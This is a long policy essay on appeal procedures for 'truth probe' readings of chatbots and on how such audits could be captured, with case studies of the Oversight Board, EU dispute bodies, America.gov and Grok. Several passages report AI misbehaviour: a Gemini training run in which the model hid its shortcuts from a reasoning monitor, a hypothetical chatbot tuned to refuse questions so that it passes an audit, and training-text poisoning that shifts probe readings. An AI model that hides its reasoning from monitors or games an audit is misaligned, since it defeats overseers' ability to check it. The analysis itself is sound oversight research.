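The election official may insist that the audits were wrong, and the health minister may insist that the probe was wrong. Both need a way to appeal. No appeal procedure for probe readings is known to exist, but people can already appeal social media companies' decisions about their posts and accounts, and there are several years of results from those systems.

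### The Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board began work in 2020. People can apply to it after losing an appeal within Meta, and Meta can also refer cases. The Board receives hundreds of thousands of applications a year and decides a few dozen, mostly ones that raise a wider problem. By the end of 2025, it had taken on its first case about how Meta disables accounts, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). It announced another on December 2, 2026, about an Instagram account whose profile picture showed Romanian fascist leaders (Oversight Board, *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case*, 2026).

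Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's decision on an individual post, but it can reject the Board's recommendations and the policy advisory opinions it sometimes requests. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) reports that 74 percent of its 317 recommendations since 2021 are implemented, in progress or things Meta says it already does. Counting the last group makes the Board's influence look larger than it is.

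The Oversight Board has overturned Meta in most of its cases, but this is a poor guide to how often Meta is wrong, because the Board picks difficult cases. It also issues "summary" decisions, which its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* reserves for posts on which Meta changed its mind after the Board selected the case. For similar reasons, the overturn rate of a body that reviewed a few dozen probe readings a year could not be used as the probe's error rate.

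The Oversight Board's most relevant work is its 2023 opinion, *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation*. Meta had asked whether it should keep removing about 80 false claims. The opinion reports that Meta removed 27 million posts under this policy between March 2020 and July 2022 and restored 1.3 million on appeal, or about 5 percent. The true share of mistakes is unknown because Meta reviewed appeals only when it had the capacity.

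Those appeals could correct a moderator's misreading of a post but were not designed to correct the list. Meta chose which claims to ask about, and public health authorities told it whether they were false and likely to cause harm. By the time of the opinion, Meta had not asked the authorities again whether the 80 claims still belonged on the list, although it had already had to change two, on the virus's origin and its death rate.

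The Board let Meta keep removing the claims while the World Health Organization's emergency declaration lasted, but it asked for a way to challenge the list of claims. Outsiders could dispute the assessment of a claim. Meta would also review every claim on a published schedule, such as every three or six months, and keep a public log of changes. A claim would count as false if it was false on the best evidence available at the last review. The Board also wanted a different fact-checker to hear any appeal against a fact-checking label.

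Much of this became moot in June 2023, when Meta dropped its COVID-19 misinformation rules in countries that no longer treated the pandemic as an emergency, including the United States, according to Engadget's *Meta rolls back COVID-19 misinformation rules in many countries*. The Board's distinction is still useful for probes. An appeal against one reading can correct one mistake, but a bad label set affects every reading the probe gives, so people need a way to challenge the label set too.

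### Europe's dispute bodies

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users two kinds of appeal. Under the first, set out in Article 20, online platforms must run a free internal complaints system and may not decide complaints by automated means alone. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users have contested 165 million decisions this way and that platforms reversed about 30 percent of them.

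Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. There were eleven such bodies in September 2026. They normally have 90 days to decide, or 180 in complex cases, according to the Czech telecoms regulator CTU (*Out-of-court dispute settlement body*). Platforms must engage with them in good faith but do not have to follow their decisions, and users can go to court at any time.

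One of the bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives these results for the decisions it made:

| What happened | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The platform did not supply the content, so the user won by default | 7,378 | 72% |
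| The Centre saw the content and overturned the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| The Centre saw the content and upheld the platform | 1,193 | 12% |

Counting defaults, users therefore won about 88 percent of the decisions, but they won only 59 percent of those in which someone reviewed the content. Most defaults concerned suspended accounts. A default win may achieve very little, because a platform that would not send the evidence can also ignore the decision.

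Platforms vary widely in how often they comply. Another dispute settlement body, User Rights in Berlin, found that TikTok ended up handling content as the body had recommended nearly 90 percent of the time, and Meta's platforms around 13 percent (Eder, Russo and colleagues, *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*). Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in showing that the system is useful, but the low Meta figure does not support that case. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three civil society groups and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an external study published in November 2026, calls the system "operational and developing" and lists the implementation of decisions among five problem areas.

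Misinformation cases went differently from the rest. The Centre reviewed 322 of them and overturned the platform's decision in 96, or 30 percent. In all 96, the platform had left the post up. The Centre upheld all 12 decisions to remove a post as misinformation, although 12 cases are too few to show much.

The Centre decides whether the platform followed its own policies, not what is true. In one case, someone had used AI to put a false voiceover on a newsreader's report about Russian missiles. The Centre found that the video broke TikTok's rules on AI-generated content, without needing to establish where any missile had landed. An appeal against a probe reading could work the same way, by checking whether the auditor followed a published method. That would be enough to correct many bad readings, but it would not help if the method itself was unsound.

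### Why the EU system differs from its design

The European system grew partly out of a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec. In their version, the platform had to obey the ruling, and the complainant paid a fee that the platform refunded if the complaint succeeded. Platforms made more accurate decisions under these rules. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) explains that the final law weakened both features. Lawmakers made the rulings non-binding because critics feared a privatised court system. They kept the refundable fee but made it small and optional. Users choose which body to use, so competition has pushed the fee to zero.

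Someone who values winning at b and pays a refundable fee f will appeal if the chance of success p satisfies

p × b > (1 − p) × f, or p > f / (b + f).

With a fee of €10 and a win worth €20, a complaint is worth bringing if it has more than one chance in three of succeeding. With no fee, even a very weak complaint is worth bringing, ignoring the time it takes. Sullivan and his co-authors argue that free appeals have produced quantity at the expense of quality. They write for an industry partnership whose members pay for the appeals, but User Rights did reject 4,281 of its 8,749 cases as inadmissible.

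A €10 fee would not discourage a health ministry from appealing against every reading it disliked. It would make more sense to let individuals appeal probe readings for free and to charge governments and developers the cost of the rerun if they lose.

None of this gives chatbot users a right of appeal today. The EU added ChatGPT to its list of very large online search engines in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). But Articles 20 and 21 are in the part of the Act that covers online platforms (see the contents list in EMR, 2022), and they concern what a platform does about users' posts and accounts, not the answers a chatbot generates. They therefore probably don't apply to a disputed ChatGPT answer, though no known ruling addresses this.

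### Who could appeal

The procedure described from here on is a construction from these precedents. Four kinds of appellant have a plausible claim to be heard.

The developer has the most obvious claim to an appeal, because a published reading can suggest that its chatbot is dishonest. A public body that the reading contradicts should also be able to appeal, even though governments might abuse the right. The health minister has good technical objections, and refusing to hear them would make the reading less credible. But her appeal should have to identify a fault in the measurement, not just object that the reading contradicts the official position.

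The adjudicator should be able to take down a reading about a person named in the claim while the appeal is pending, because that person has the most to lose. A high reading for "The county clerk changed 4,000 votes", for example, could ruin an innocent clerk long before anyone reruns the probe. A reading about a virus or a national vote total can stay up with a note that it is under appeal.

An ordinary user has a weaker claim, unless somebody used the reading to change or label the user's answer. Other users could report a suspected fault without starting a formal appeal, as users of US government chatbots already can under M-26-04. Groups could also appeal on users' behalf. The three civil society groups that took disputes to Appeals Centre Europe showed patterns across many posts, and a group could do the same for a label set that failed on one subject.

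A popular claim might attract thousands of identical appeals. Article 21 lets a platform refuse a dispute if one about the same information, on the same grounds, has already been resolved. Probe appeals would need a similar rule, with an exception for new evidence.

### What the appellant would have to see

Nobody can contest a reading of 0.15 from the number alone. The minister would need the following:

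| What the auditor discloses | What it lets the appellant check |
|---|---|
| The exact sentence and all the text before it, including any system prompt | Whether the auditor tested the disputed claim, and whether an instruction shifted the reading |
| The model version | Whether this is the model the public used |
| The layer and token position | Whether another reasonable choice gives a different result |
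| The label set, and who labelled it | Whether it suits the claim, and whose judgement the probe learned |
| The probe's direction, offset and threshold | Whether the reading can be reproduced |
| Error rates, and the kind of statement they came from | Whether the rates apply to a political claim |
| Every other reading the auditor took, including those from other probes | Whether the auditor published only the convenient ones |

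For an open-weight model, the auditor could publish all of this, unless the text before the sentence came from a real user's conversation. The developer of a closed model has more to protect, because the weights are worth a great deal to competitors and the system prompt may contain commercial or security information.

Courts have reached different results in similar disputes over secret software. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a judge consider a computer-generated risk score when sentencing a man who could not see how its developer calculated it. The court required written warnings about the score's limits and said the score could not be the deciding factor. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ruled that a murder defendant's experts could examine the source code of a program that had linked him to DNA evidence. They had to work under a protective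 order limiting who could see the material and what they could do with it.

*Pickett* is the better model for a probe, because warnings cannot help an appellant find a mistake. In a milder European example, YouTube refused in 2025 to give Appeals Centre Europe the material it needed, saying the Centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards (*YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*). The two later signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube began sending cases.

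To let someone appeal against a probe reading, the developer could give an independent inspector access to the model under a confidentiality agreement. The appellant would choose the tests, and the inspector would run them. The developer could ask the inspector to remove trade secrets from the report, but not results. The appellant's choice of tests is essential because an inspector who could run only the developer's tests would mostly be confirming the developer's account.

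Somebody will still refuse to cooperate, so the procedure needs a default rule, which should go against whoever withholds the material. Appeals Centre Europe decides for the user when a platform withholds the content, but copying that rule directly would let a developer embarrassed by a reading get it withdrawn by refusing access. If the auditor will not disclose the label set, the adjudicator withdraws the reading. If the developer or the department blocks a rerun, the reading stays up, with a note that it could not be checked and the name of the party that blocked the rerun.

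### Grounds and remedies

An appeal could rest on any of five grounds:

| Ground | Example | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong wording | The auditor tested "man-made" when the chatbot's answer was about a laboratory leak | Rerun with the right sentence |
| Unsuitable label set | The labels cover film genres and the claim is about virology | Rerun with a set chosen in advance, or withdraw |
| Unstable reading | Small changes in wording move the score across the threshold | Annotate with the full range, or withdraw |
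| New evidence | Investigators publish records from a laboratory | Annotate, and review any conclusion drawn from the reading |
| Not an empirical claim | "Voter fraud is a serious problem" | Withdraw |

New evidence needs different treatment from the other grounds for appeal because it does not show that the auditor made a mistake. If records of an infected laboratory worker appeared next month, a reading of 0.15 would still accurately describe a model trained before then. The auditor should add the dates of the model's training cutoff and the new evidence. Rerunning the probe on the same model would add nothing unless the prompt included the records, which would test something else.

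Appellants could exploit instability more easily than any other ground for appeal. Suppose each harmless rewording has a 5 percent chance of pushing a reading across the threshold, independently of the others. An appellant who tries 20 rewordings then has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent chance that at least one will push the reading across. Both sides should therefore agree on the rewordings, and on how many may cross the threshold, before the inspector runs any of them. A different team should fit the second probe, for the same reason that the Oversight Board wanted a different fact-checker to hear appeals.

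The adjudicator can also suspend judgement on the claim, rather than on the reading, by finding that the public evidence does not settle the question. This should not be a compromise for awkward cases. Suspending judgement on a settled claim is a mistake, and the other side should be able to appeal against it.

The body that hears the appeal can reasonably require the auditor to correct or withdraw a reading, because this takes little work and doesn't change the model. If it could also order a chatbot to be retrained or its answers changed, it would have power over speech, so it should only recommend such changes and leave enforcement to a contract or a court. Meta's record in Europe suggests that many of those recommendations would not be followed.

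### The health department's appeal

The auditor publishes the reading of 0.15 for "COVID-19 came from a laboratory" and sends notice and the disclosure file to the department and the developer the same day. The minister appeals within 30 days. She argues that the label set is unsuitable, that the reading is unstable, and that the virus did come from a laboratory. The adjudicator agrees to review the first two grounds but rejects the third because it is not an objection to the measurement.

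An inspector then runs 20 agreed wordings through two probes, the auditor's own and one that another team has fitted to settled claims about past outbreaks. Both sides have agreed that the reading will stand only if at least 36 of the 40 results fall on the same side of 0.5. In this invented example, 29 fall below 0.5 and 11 above, so the minister wins the appeal. The auditor withdraws the reading and publishes the 40 results in the same place, with the reason for the withdrawal. The process should fit within the 90 days that European bodies have, of which Appeals Centre Europe uses 65 on average.

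A successful appeal does not make the chatbot's answer right. The adjudicator suspends judgement on where the virus came from, because no public evidence settles it, and recommends that the chatbot stop stating the laboratory account as fact. The department can still have the chatbot state the department's position, as long as the chatbot attributes it to the department. If the auditor also showed that the chatbot blames a laboratory only when the department's instructions are in place, that finding still stands, because it came from comparing answers, not from the probe.

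The adjudicator schedules a review in six months and records the case in a public log. Either side can ask for an earlier review if new evidence appears, such as an animal found to have been infected before the first human cases.

### The election office's appeal

The election official receives the same notice about the reading of 0.08 for "Massive fraud occurred in the 2020 US presidential election" and appeals on the same grounds. Suppose that the inspector's second probe uses settled claims about past elections and that the results are again 29 and 11. The official wins too, and the auditor withdraws the reading, because a bad measurement should not be kept just because it happened to agree with the facts.

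The official then asks the adjudicator to suspend judgement on the fraud claim, as in the health department's case. The adjudicator refuses because the public record settled that claim without any probe, so withdrawing the reading does not affect it. The adjudicator recommends that the chatbot say investigators looked for massive fraud and did not find it. If the office wants the chatbot to mention the official's contrary view, the chatbot has to include that finding alongside it.

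There is no six-month review, because no evidence is pending. The official could reopen the case with ballot records that earlier investigators had not seen and that pointed to large-scale fraud. A speech repeating the allegation would not be enough. Neither would a new government statement that the fraud took place, because a change in the official position is not evidence about the votes.

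## How could the system be captured?

In both invented appeals, the inspector was honest and the adjudicator had no stake in the result. A government or company with a lot to lose might try to change that. A supposedly neutral process is captured when an interest it was meant to judge takes control of it. In *Truthful AI*, Evans and colleagues propose bodies to rule on AI statements, but they warn that an official arbiter of truth could stop a society from correcting its own mistakes. Somebody might take over the arbiter to spread propaganda or censor opponents. The arbiter could also block correction by accident, if past rulings harden into a fixed idea of what is true, much as Facebook's list of false claims did for a few months in 2021.

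No political audits based on truth probes are known to exist, so there are no known cases of anyone capturing one. But the way a probe works shows where someone could interfere, and governments and owners already influence chatbots in ways that would also work on these audits.

### From the label set to the headline

Anyone who controls a step between the label set and the published reading can influence the result:

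| Step | Who controls it | How they could bend it | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Auditor, or whoever writes the labels | Mark doubtful statements true or false to suit one side | A second label set from another team |
| Claims | Auditor or funder | Test only claims that embarrass one party | A list published before the test |
| Wording | Auditor | Test "massive fraud" when the dispute is about any fraud | Agreed rewordings |
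| Baseline prompt | Auditor, developer or agency | Add a persona, which can reverse readings on disputed claims | A rerun without it |
| Layer and threshold | Auditor | Choose them after seeing the readings | Readings from every layer |
| Training text | Developer, or a government that directs it | Add many documents that favour one account | Training records, or models from other developers |
| Adjudicator | Whoever appoints and pays | Choose allies, or cut the budget after a bad ruling | Public records of appointments and funding |
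| Publication | Auditor or developer | Withhold awkward readings | A register of every test |

An auditor could capture the system without lying, by choosing which readings to publish. Suppose the auditor tests one claim with three label sets, four wordings, five layers and two baseline prompts, which gives 120 readings. If 114 of them fall below 0.5, the auditor can still publish one of the other six, with full instructions for reproducing it. Anyone who reruns that test will get the same number but won't learn about the other 119 readings.

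The threshold is just as easy to manipulate. Suppose a chatbot denies four statements whose probe readings are 0.55, 0.62, 0.71 and 0.93. It appears to contradict itself four times if the threshold is 0.5, but only once if the threshold is 0.9.

A builder can also slant a label set without mislabelling anything. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares Wikipedia with Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's language model. Both report that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed a law in 2019 banning abortion once a doctor can detect cardiac activity in an embryo. Grokipedia's sentence begins by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". A political text classifier put the probability that the author supports conservatives at 0.000005 for Wikipedia's sentence and 0.9999996 for Grokipedia's. These numbers are a poor guide to the size of the slant, since a few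 words made the difference. Both sentences are true, so a builder could correctly label either one true. A probe trained on thousands of sentences from one encyclopedia might then learn to associate truth with that encyclopedia's phrasing. This is a guess, but fitting the same kind of probe to each encyclopedia would be an easy way to test it.

Changing the model's training text takes more resources than changing the probe, but it would be the hardest kind of capture for an outside auditor to detect. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, about 12,000 synthetic documents were enough to shift the probe readings of a copy of the model towards the account in those documents. Even an honest auditor with a well-made probe would have accurately reported the shifted readings.

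### The America.gov chatbot

In September 2026, the U.S. government's America.gov chatbot contradicted President Trump, who had just launched it. Trump presented it on September 29 as a single entry point to federal services. The White House's National Design Studio built America.gov, and the General Services Administration (GSA), a federal agency, runs it (Stan, 2026, *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*). The chatbot uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok and draws its answers from about 29,000 government websites.

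The chatbot's answers began to change while he was still speaking, according to Weissert (2026) in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*. Other reporters tested it that day and the next. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, checked claims that Trump often makes, and Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, compared her results with those of colleagues in other states. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) gives the answers AFP reported on both days.

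| When | Question | Response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 29, at first | Was there widespread fraud in 2020? | Official assessments found none large enough to change the outcome | The Straits Times |
| September 29, during the launch event | The 2020 election, and Trump's impeachments and felony convictions | Declined "political questions" | Weissert |
| September 29, morning | Have grocery prices come way down? | No, according to official price data | Legum |
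| September 29, afternoon | The same question | Declined | Legum |
| September 29, evening | Similar questions | Answered again | Legum |
| September 30, morning | Who won in 2020? | Declined for some users, "Biden" for others | Lotz |
| September 30 | Was there widespread fraud in 2020? | Declined to analyse "past elections" | The Straits Times |
| September 30 | Was inflation under Biden the worst ever? | No, according to official price data | The Straits Times |
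| September 30, late afternoon | Who won in 2020? | Biden | Lotz |

The chatbot began refusing questions about 2020 on the first day, but never for every user, and by the end of the second day it had stopped refusing at least one reporter. Even while it refused those questions, it kept contradicting Trump about inflation. The account that it told the truth on Tuesday and went quiet on Wednesday is therefore incomplete.

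Nobody outside the government knows why. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Lotz innocent explanations. Questions about the election might be close to the limit of what a model treats as too political, so the response varies by chance. Gemini and Grok might also handle them differently. According to the site, it may reuse stored answers for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads an AI evaluation foundation, agreed that chance could be responsible, but said the guardrails might also be pushing answers towards what the president or his party wants.

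Lotz and an editor in New Jersey each asked the chatbot about the 2020 election, January 6 and Barack Obama's birthplace, and it refused all six times. Chance alone seems unlikely to explain this. If the chatbot had refused each question independently half the time, six refusals would happen once in 64 tries. But stored answers, or a system that sent both users to the same model, would make the refusals correlated without anyone ordering them. The timing is also suspicious, although the site was getting its first heavy use then.

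Legum blamed the administration, but he did not show who had changed what. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information, and the GSA did not immediately answer questions about its guardrails. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have established the cause.

A truth probe would have been little help in explaining the refusals, because it would probably have given a high reading for "Joe Biden won the 2020 election" whether they came from chance, a filter or an order from the White House. A refusal also makes no factual claim that an auditor could compare with the reading, so an audit that counted only contradictions would give a perfect score to a chatbot that never answered. Auditors would have to count refusals as well, and repeat each question at different times and from different places. With a dated log of the site's instructions,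 filters and choice of model, they could probably find the cause quickly.

### Grok and its owner

Outsiders learned much more about Grok because they could see its instructions. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after an employee added a passage about "white genocide" in South Africa and the chatbot repeated the idea in public.

In June 2025, xAI's owner, Elon Musk, accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" for saying that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, and he promised to fix it. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the newspaper later reran 41 political questions under the prompts xAI had used on different dates. Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when given the May prompt, but named the left when given the early July prompt, which included an instruction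 to be "politically incorrect".

By July 11, the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). So an owner can change a chatbot's politics quickly and still not get exactly the politics he wants. The July instructions also led Grok to praise Hitler, which xAI presumably did not want and had to apologise for.

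Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported at the time that it was unclear whether Musk was behind the changes to Grok. One case strongly suggests that he was. After Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning". The new answer was low fertility rates, one of his main concerns, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

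The slant in Grok's answers did not require a probe. A version sold to businesses without the same instructions answered the same questions much more neutrally, which is good evidence that the instructions caused the slant.

Even when prompts are public, a model's owner could influence how neutrality is measured. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a paper on auditing models for ideological bias, uses the Grok 4 prompt as its neutral baseline. That prompt tells Grok to "trust your own knowledge and values" and, on some political questions, to pursue a non-partisan view. It is a sensible baseline for detecting later changes because xAI used it, but using it to measure neutrality would let the owner decide what counts as neutral.

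A new release can also change a chatbot's behaviour in ways that a single set of questions would miss. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July. When asked about abortion, Grok 3 took a position in at most 8 percent of its answers to the opening question and the first follow-up pressing it for one. Grok 4.3 was more willing to answer conservatives. Grok was also the only system tested whose answers on gun control mirrored the identity a user had revealed while discussing abortion. An auditor who always posed as the same anonymous user would have missed these patterns. A single AI model graded the answers, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

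### States that run their own fact-checking

A government can also build the whole process itself. *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (Asmolov, 2026) describes how Russia has done this with fact-checking. Its state-backed War on Fakes project endorses claims that fit the official account and dismisses the rest as manipulation. During the pandemic, another project, Coronafake, asked the public to collect news reports that contradicted official figures, including the number of deaths. Russia also sponsors a Global Fact-Checking Network, whose name closely resembles that of the independent International Fact-Checking Network.

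A captured system may still produce some accurate checks. Fact-checkers linked to the Iranian government pointed to AI-altered protest images to argue that the protests were staged. The images had been altered, but that doesn't show that the protests were staged. An agency could misuse a probe in the same way, by publishing a genuine reading of 0.1 for one exaggerated sentence about a massacre and presenting it as evidence that there had been no massacre.

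Asmolov expects governments to add AI to these systems, but there is little evidence so far. The head of the Russian news agency TASS has said the Global Fact-Checking Network uses AI to identify false information, which Asmolov treats as a statement of intent. There is better evidence about the models themselves, as journalists found that two Russian chatbots, GigaChat and YandexGPT, heavily censored answers about the war in Ukraine.

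Suppose such a government commissioned a truth probe. Its ministry could write the label set, a national developer could train the model on approved text, and a state university could run the test. The government could then publish every parameter and invite foreign critics to reproduce the reading. The critics would get the same result, because the government's influence enters before the reading is produced. Openness helps critics find flaws but doesn't enable them to make the government act on what they find.

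Asmolov suggests using AI to show how different groups interpret an event, and no longer treating it as a judge of true and false. He insists that this does not make all claims equally valid. His approach would suit a question such as who bears the blame for a war. It is riskier for a count of votes or deaths, because if the evidence contradicts a government's version, that government would welcome having it listed as one perspective among several.

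### Pressure without an order

Officials in democracies can influence a private chatbot without owning it or passing a law. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after a report that chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He demanded internal records about how the companies shaped such answers, and suggested they might have broken the state's consumer protection law. Evidence could not settle such a ranking. A company that received such a letter could easily avoid further trouble by having its chatbot decline the question, and the public would never learn whether the letter was the reason.

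The US Supreme Court dealt with informal government pressure twice in 2024. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, the gun-rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had pushed insurers to cut ties with it after a school shooting. She allegedly told executives at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Court held unanimously that the alleged conduct, if proven, would violate the First Amendment. An official may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but may not use the power of her office to coerce them.

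*Murthy v. Missouri* shows how hard it is to get a court to rule on government pressure. Two states and five social media users sued over federal officials' repeated requests that platforms remove posts, including some about COVID-19 and elections. The Court ruled 6 to 3 that they lacked standing, meaning they had not shown the kind of injury that would let a court hear the case, so it did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had begun doing so before many of the requests, so the users could not trace particular removals to particular officials.

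Government pressure on a chatbot developer could easily fall into the gap between these two cases. Vullo allegedly made a specific offer to companies she regulated. If a developer quietly retrains its model after a few unfriendly phone calls, its users are in the same position as the users in *Murthy*, or a worse one. People know when a platform has removed their posts, but nobody knows what answer a chatbot would otherwise have given. Even after the gun group's victory, an appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from its claim for damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

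Probe readings could make political pressure on developers to change particular answers look more respectable. An official who would sound partisan writing "your chatbot insulted the president" could instead write "your model represents this claim as false, and your chatbot asserts it." That would sound like an engineer's finding, even if she tested 200 sentences to find one that suited her. A public record of every contact between officials and developers about particular answers would help, though officials could still make their views known in speeches.

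Neither case would normally help someone who objected to America.gov. The government generally decides what its own website says, so a citizen could not easily argue that it had censored a private speaker. That argument would be stronger if the government pressed Google to change the Gemini model it offers everyone else.

### When the reading becomes a target

The cases so far involve deliberate manipulation, but a measure can also lose its value because people respond sensibly to the rewards attached to it. This is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who in 1975 described how statistical relationships broke down once policymakers relied on them for control.

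A measure is useful because it usually tracks something people care about. Once money depends on the measure, people look for the easiest way to change it, which may not involve the thing they cared about. Suppose an agency refuses to buy any chatbot whose answers conflict with its probe readings on more than five of 100 test statements, and a vendor's chatbot has 12 conflicts. The vendor could find out why and correct the model. It could also make the chatbot decline to answer on seven of the 12 statements. That takes less work and brings the conflicts down to five, but users learn less than before.

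*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who monitored only the written reasoning would have reported a large improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

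Written reasoning is text and a probe reading comes from activations, so the figures do not carry over directly. The general lesson probably still applies, which is that a probe may stop giving accurate readings of models trained against it. A developer should therefore have to disclose whether it used an auditor's probe, or anything closely based on it, in training.

### What safeguards would leave open

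Several probes from separate teams would make it harder for one auditor to choose the answer. If three probes are each wrong on 10 percent of statements, the majority is wrong on 2.8 percent when their errors are independent, but still on 10 percent when they all make the same errors. Using different funders and label sets would help make the errors more independent. It would not protect against a developer that had trained the model on one side's account, because all three probes would be reading the same model.

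Publishing a label set lets critics find slanted or mistaken labels, but it also lets a developer study the statements before the test. The auditor could prevent this by first publishing only a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters a label. After the test, the auditor would release the full set, and anyone could check that it matched the hash. Each label set would work only once, because the statements are public afterwards. A match would also show only that nobody had changed the labels, which may have been wrong from the beginning.

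Opposing parties could design the audit together, each proposing half the claims and challenging the other's wording. This is probably the best protection against a test built to embarrass one side. A party that expects to do badly may refuse to agree to anything, so there should be a deadline after which someone draws claims at random from both lists. It is harder to ensure that the audit includes claims both parties would prefer to avoid. If both had supported a disastrous war, neither would be keen to test what the chatbot says about it. Smaller parties and foreign governments would have no part in designing the audit.

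A fixed protocol would reduce the auditor's 120 possible readings to one, but it would also be worth capturing, because a bad choice of baseline prompt would affect every audit. Somebody also needs the power to amend the protocol as models change, since an instruction to read layer 15 of LLaMA-2 means little for a model with a different number of layers. Amendments should apply only to audits that have not started, which at least stops people from rewriting the rules after seeing a result.

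Staggered appointments slow down a government that wants to fill the adjudicating body with allies. On a panel of nine, with nine-year terms and one vacancy a year, a government would choose four members in four years and have a majority after a fifth. But staggering only works if members can serve out their terms. The Federal Trade Commission is supposed to have five members on staggered seven-year terms, with no more than three from one party. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democrats, and when the Commission approved its draft policy on AI accuracy the following year, only Republicans were left to vote. Drawing members by lot from a list of qualified people would take the choice away from the president, although there would then be a fight over who goes on the list.

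These measures mostly restrain auditors and governments. The developer is harder to restrain because it controls the model's training text, which outsiders can rarely see. Comparing models from several developers might show that one was unusual, but not whether that model or the others were right. Access to training records may therefore be more useful than a fourth or fifth probe.

### The cost of refusing all probes

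A legislature might reasonably consider banning probes from political disputes, since their readings can be distorted in so many ways. A ban would keep misleading scores out of the headlines, but developers could still examine their own models, and governments could still ask them privately what they had found. The public would lose the chance to check evidence that the people most able to steer a chatbot would still have.

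How much the public would lose from a ban on probes depends on where the steering happens. For Grok, old prompts and repeated questions provided enough evidence without a probe. For America.gov, the missing evidence was a log, which a probe could not have replaced. In either case, the public would have lost very little from a ban, as long as the law required operators to publish their instructions and record every change.

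The developer of the Chinese Qwen models built in the official account through training, so there is no instruction that could be published, and a hostile developer is unlikely to release its training records. Casademunt and colleagues still learned a good deal by questioning the models in different ways, and on the larger model this detected false answers better than their probe did. But a developer could also train a model to resist that kind of questioning. Access to the activations would give an outside team a second way to look for suppressed knowledge, even if that method raised many false alarms.

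A narrower rule would let outsiders run probes and publish all their readings, but bar agencies from fining a developer, canceling a contract or changing a chatbot's answer because of a reading alone. A reading could justify a request for prompts, logs and training records, but any penalty would have to be based on that material. This would reduce what developers could gain by gaming the score and what officials could gain by choosing the auditor. Someone would still have to make the developer hand over the records. In the United States, that would usually be a regulator whose members the president appoints, or a court, which might take years.
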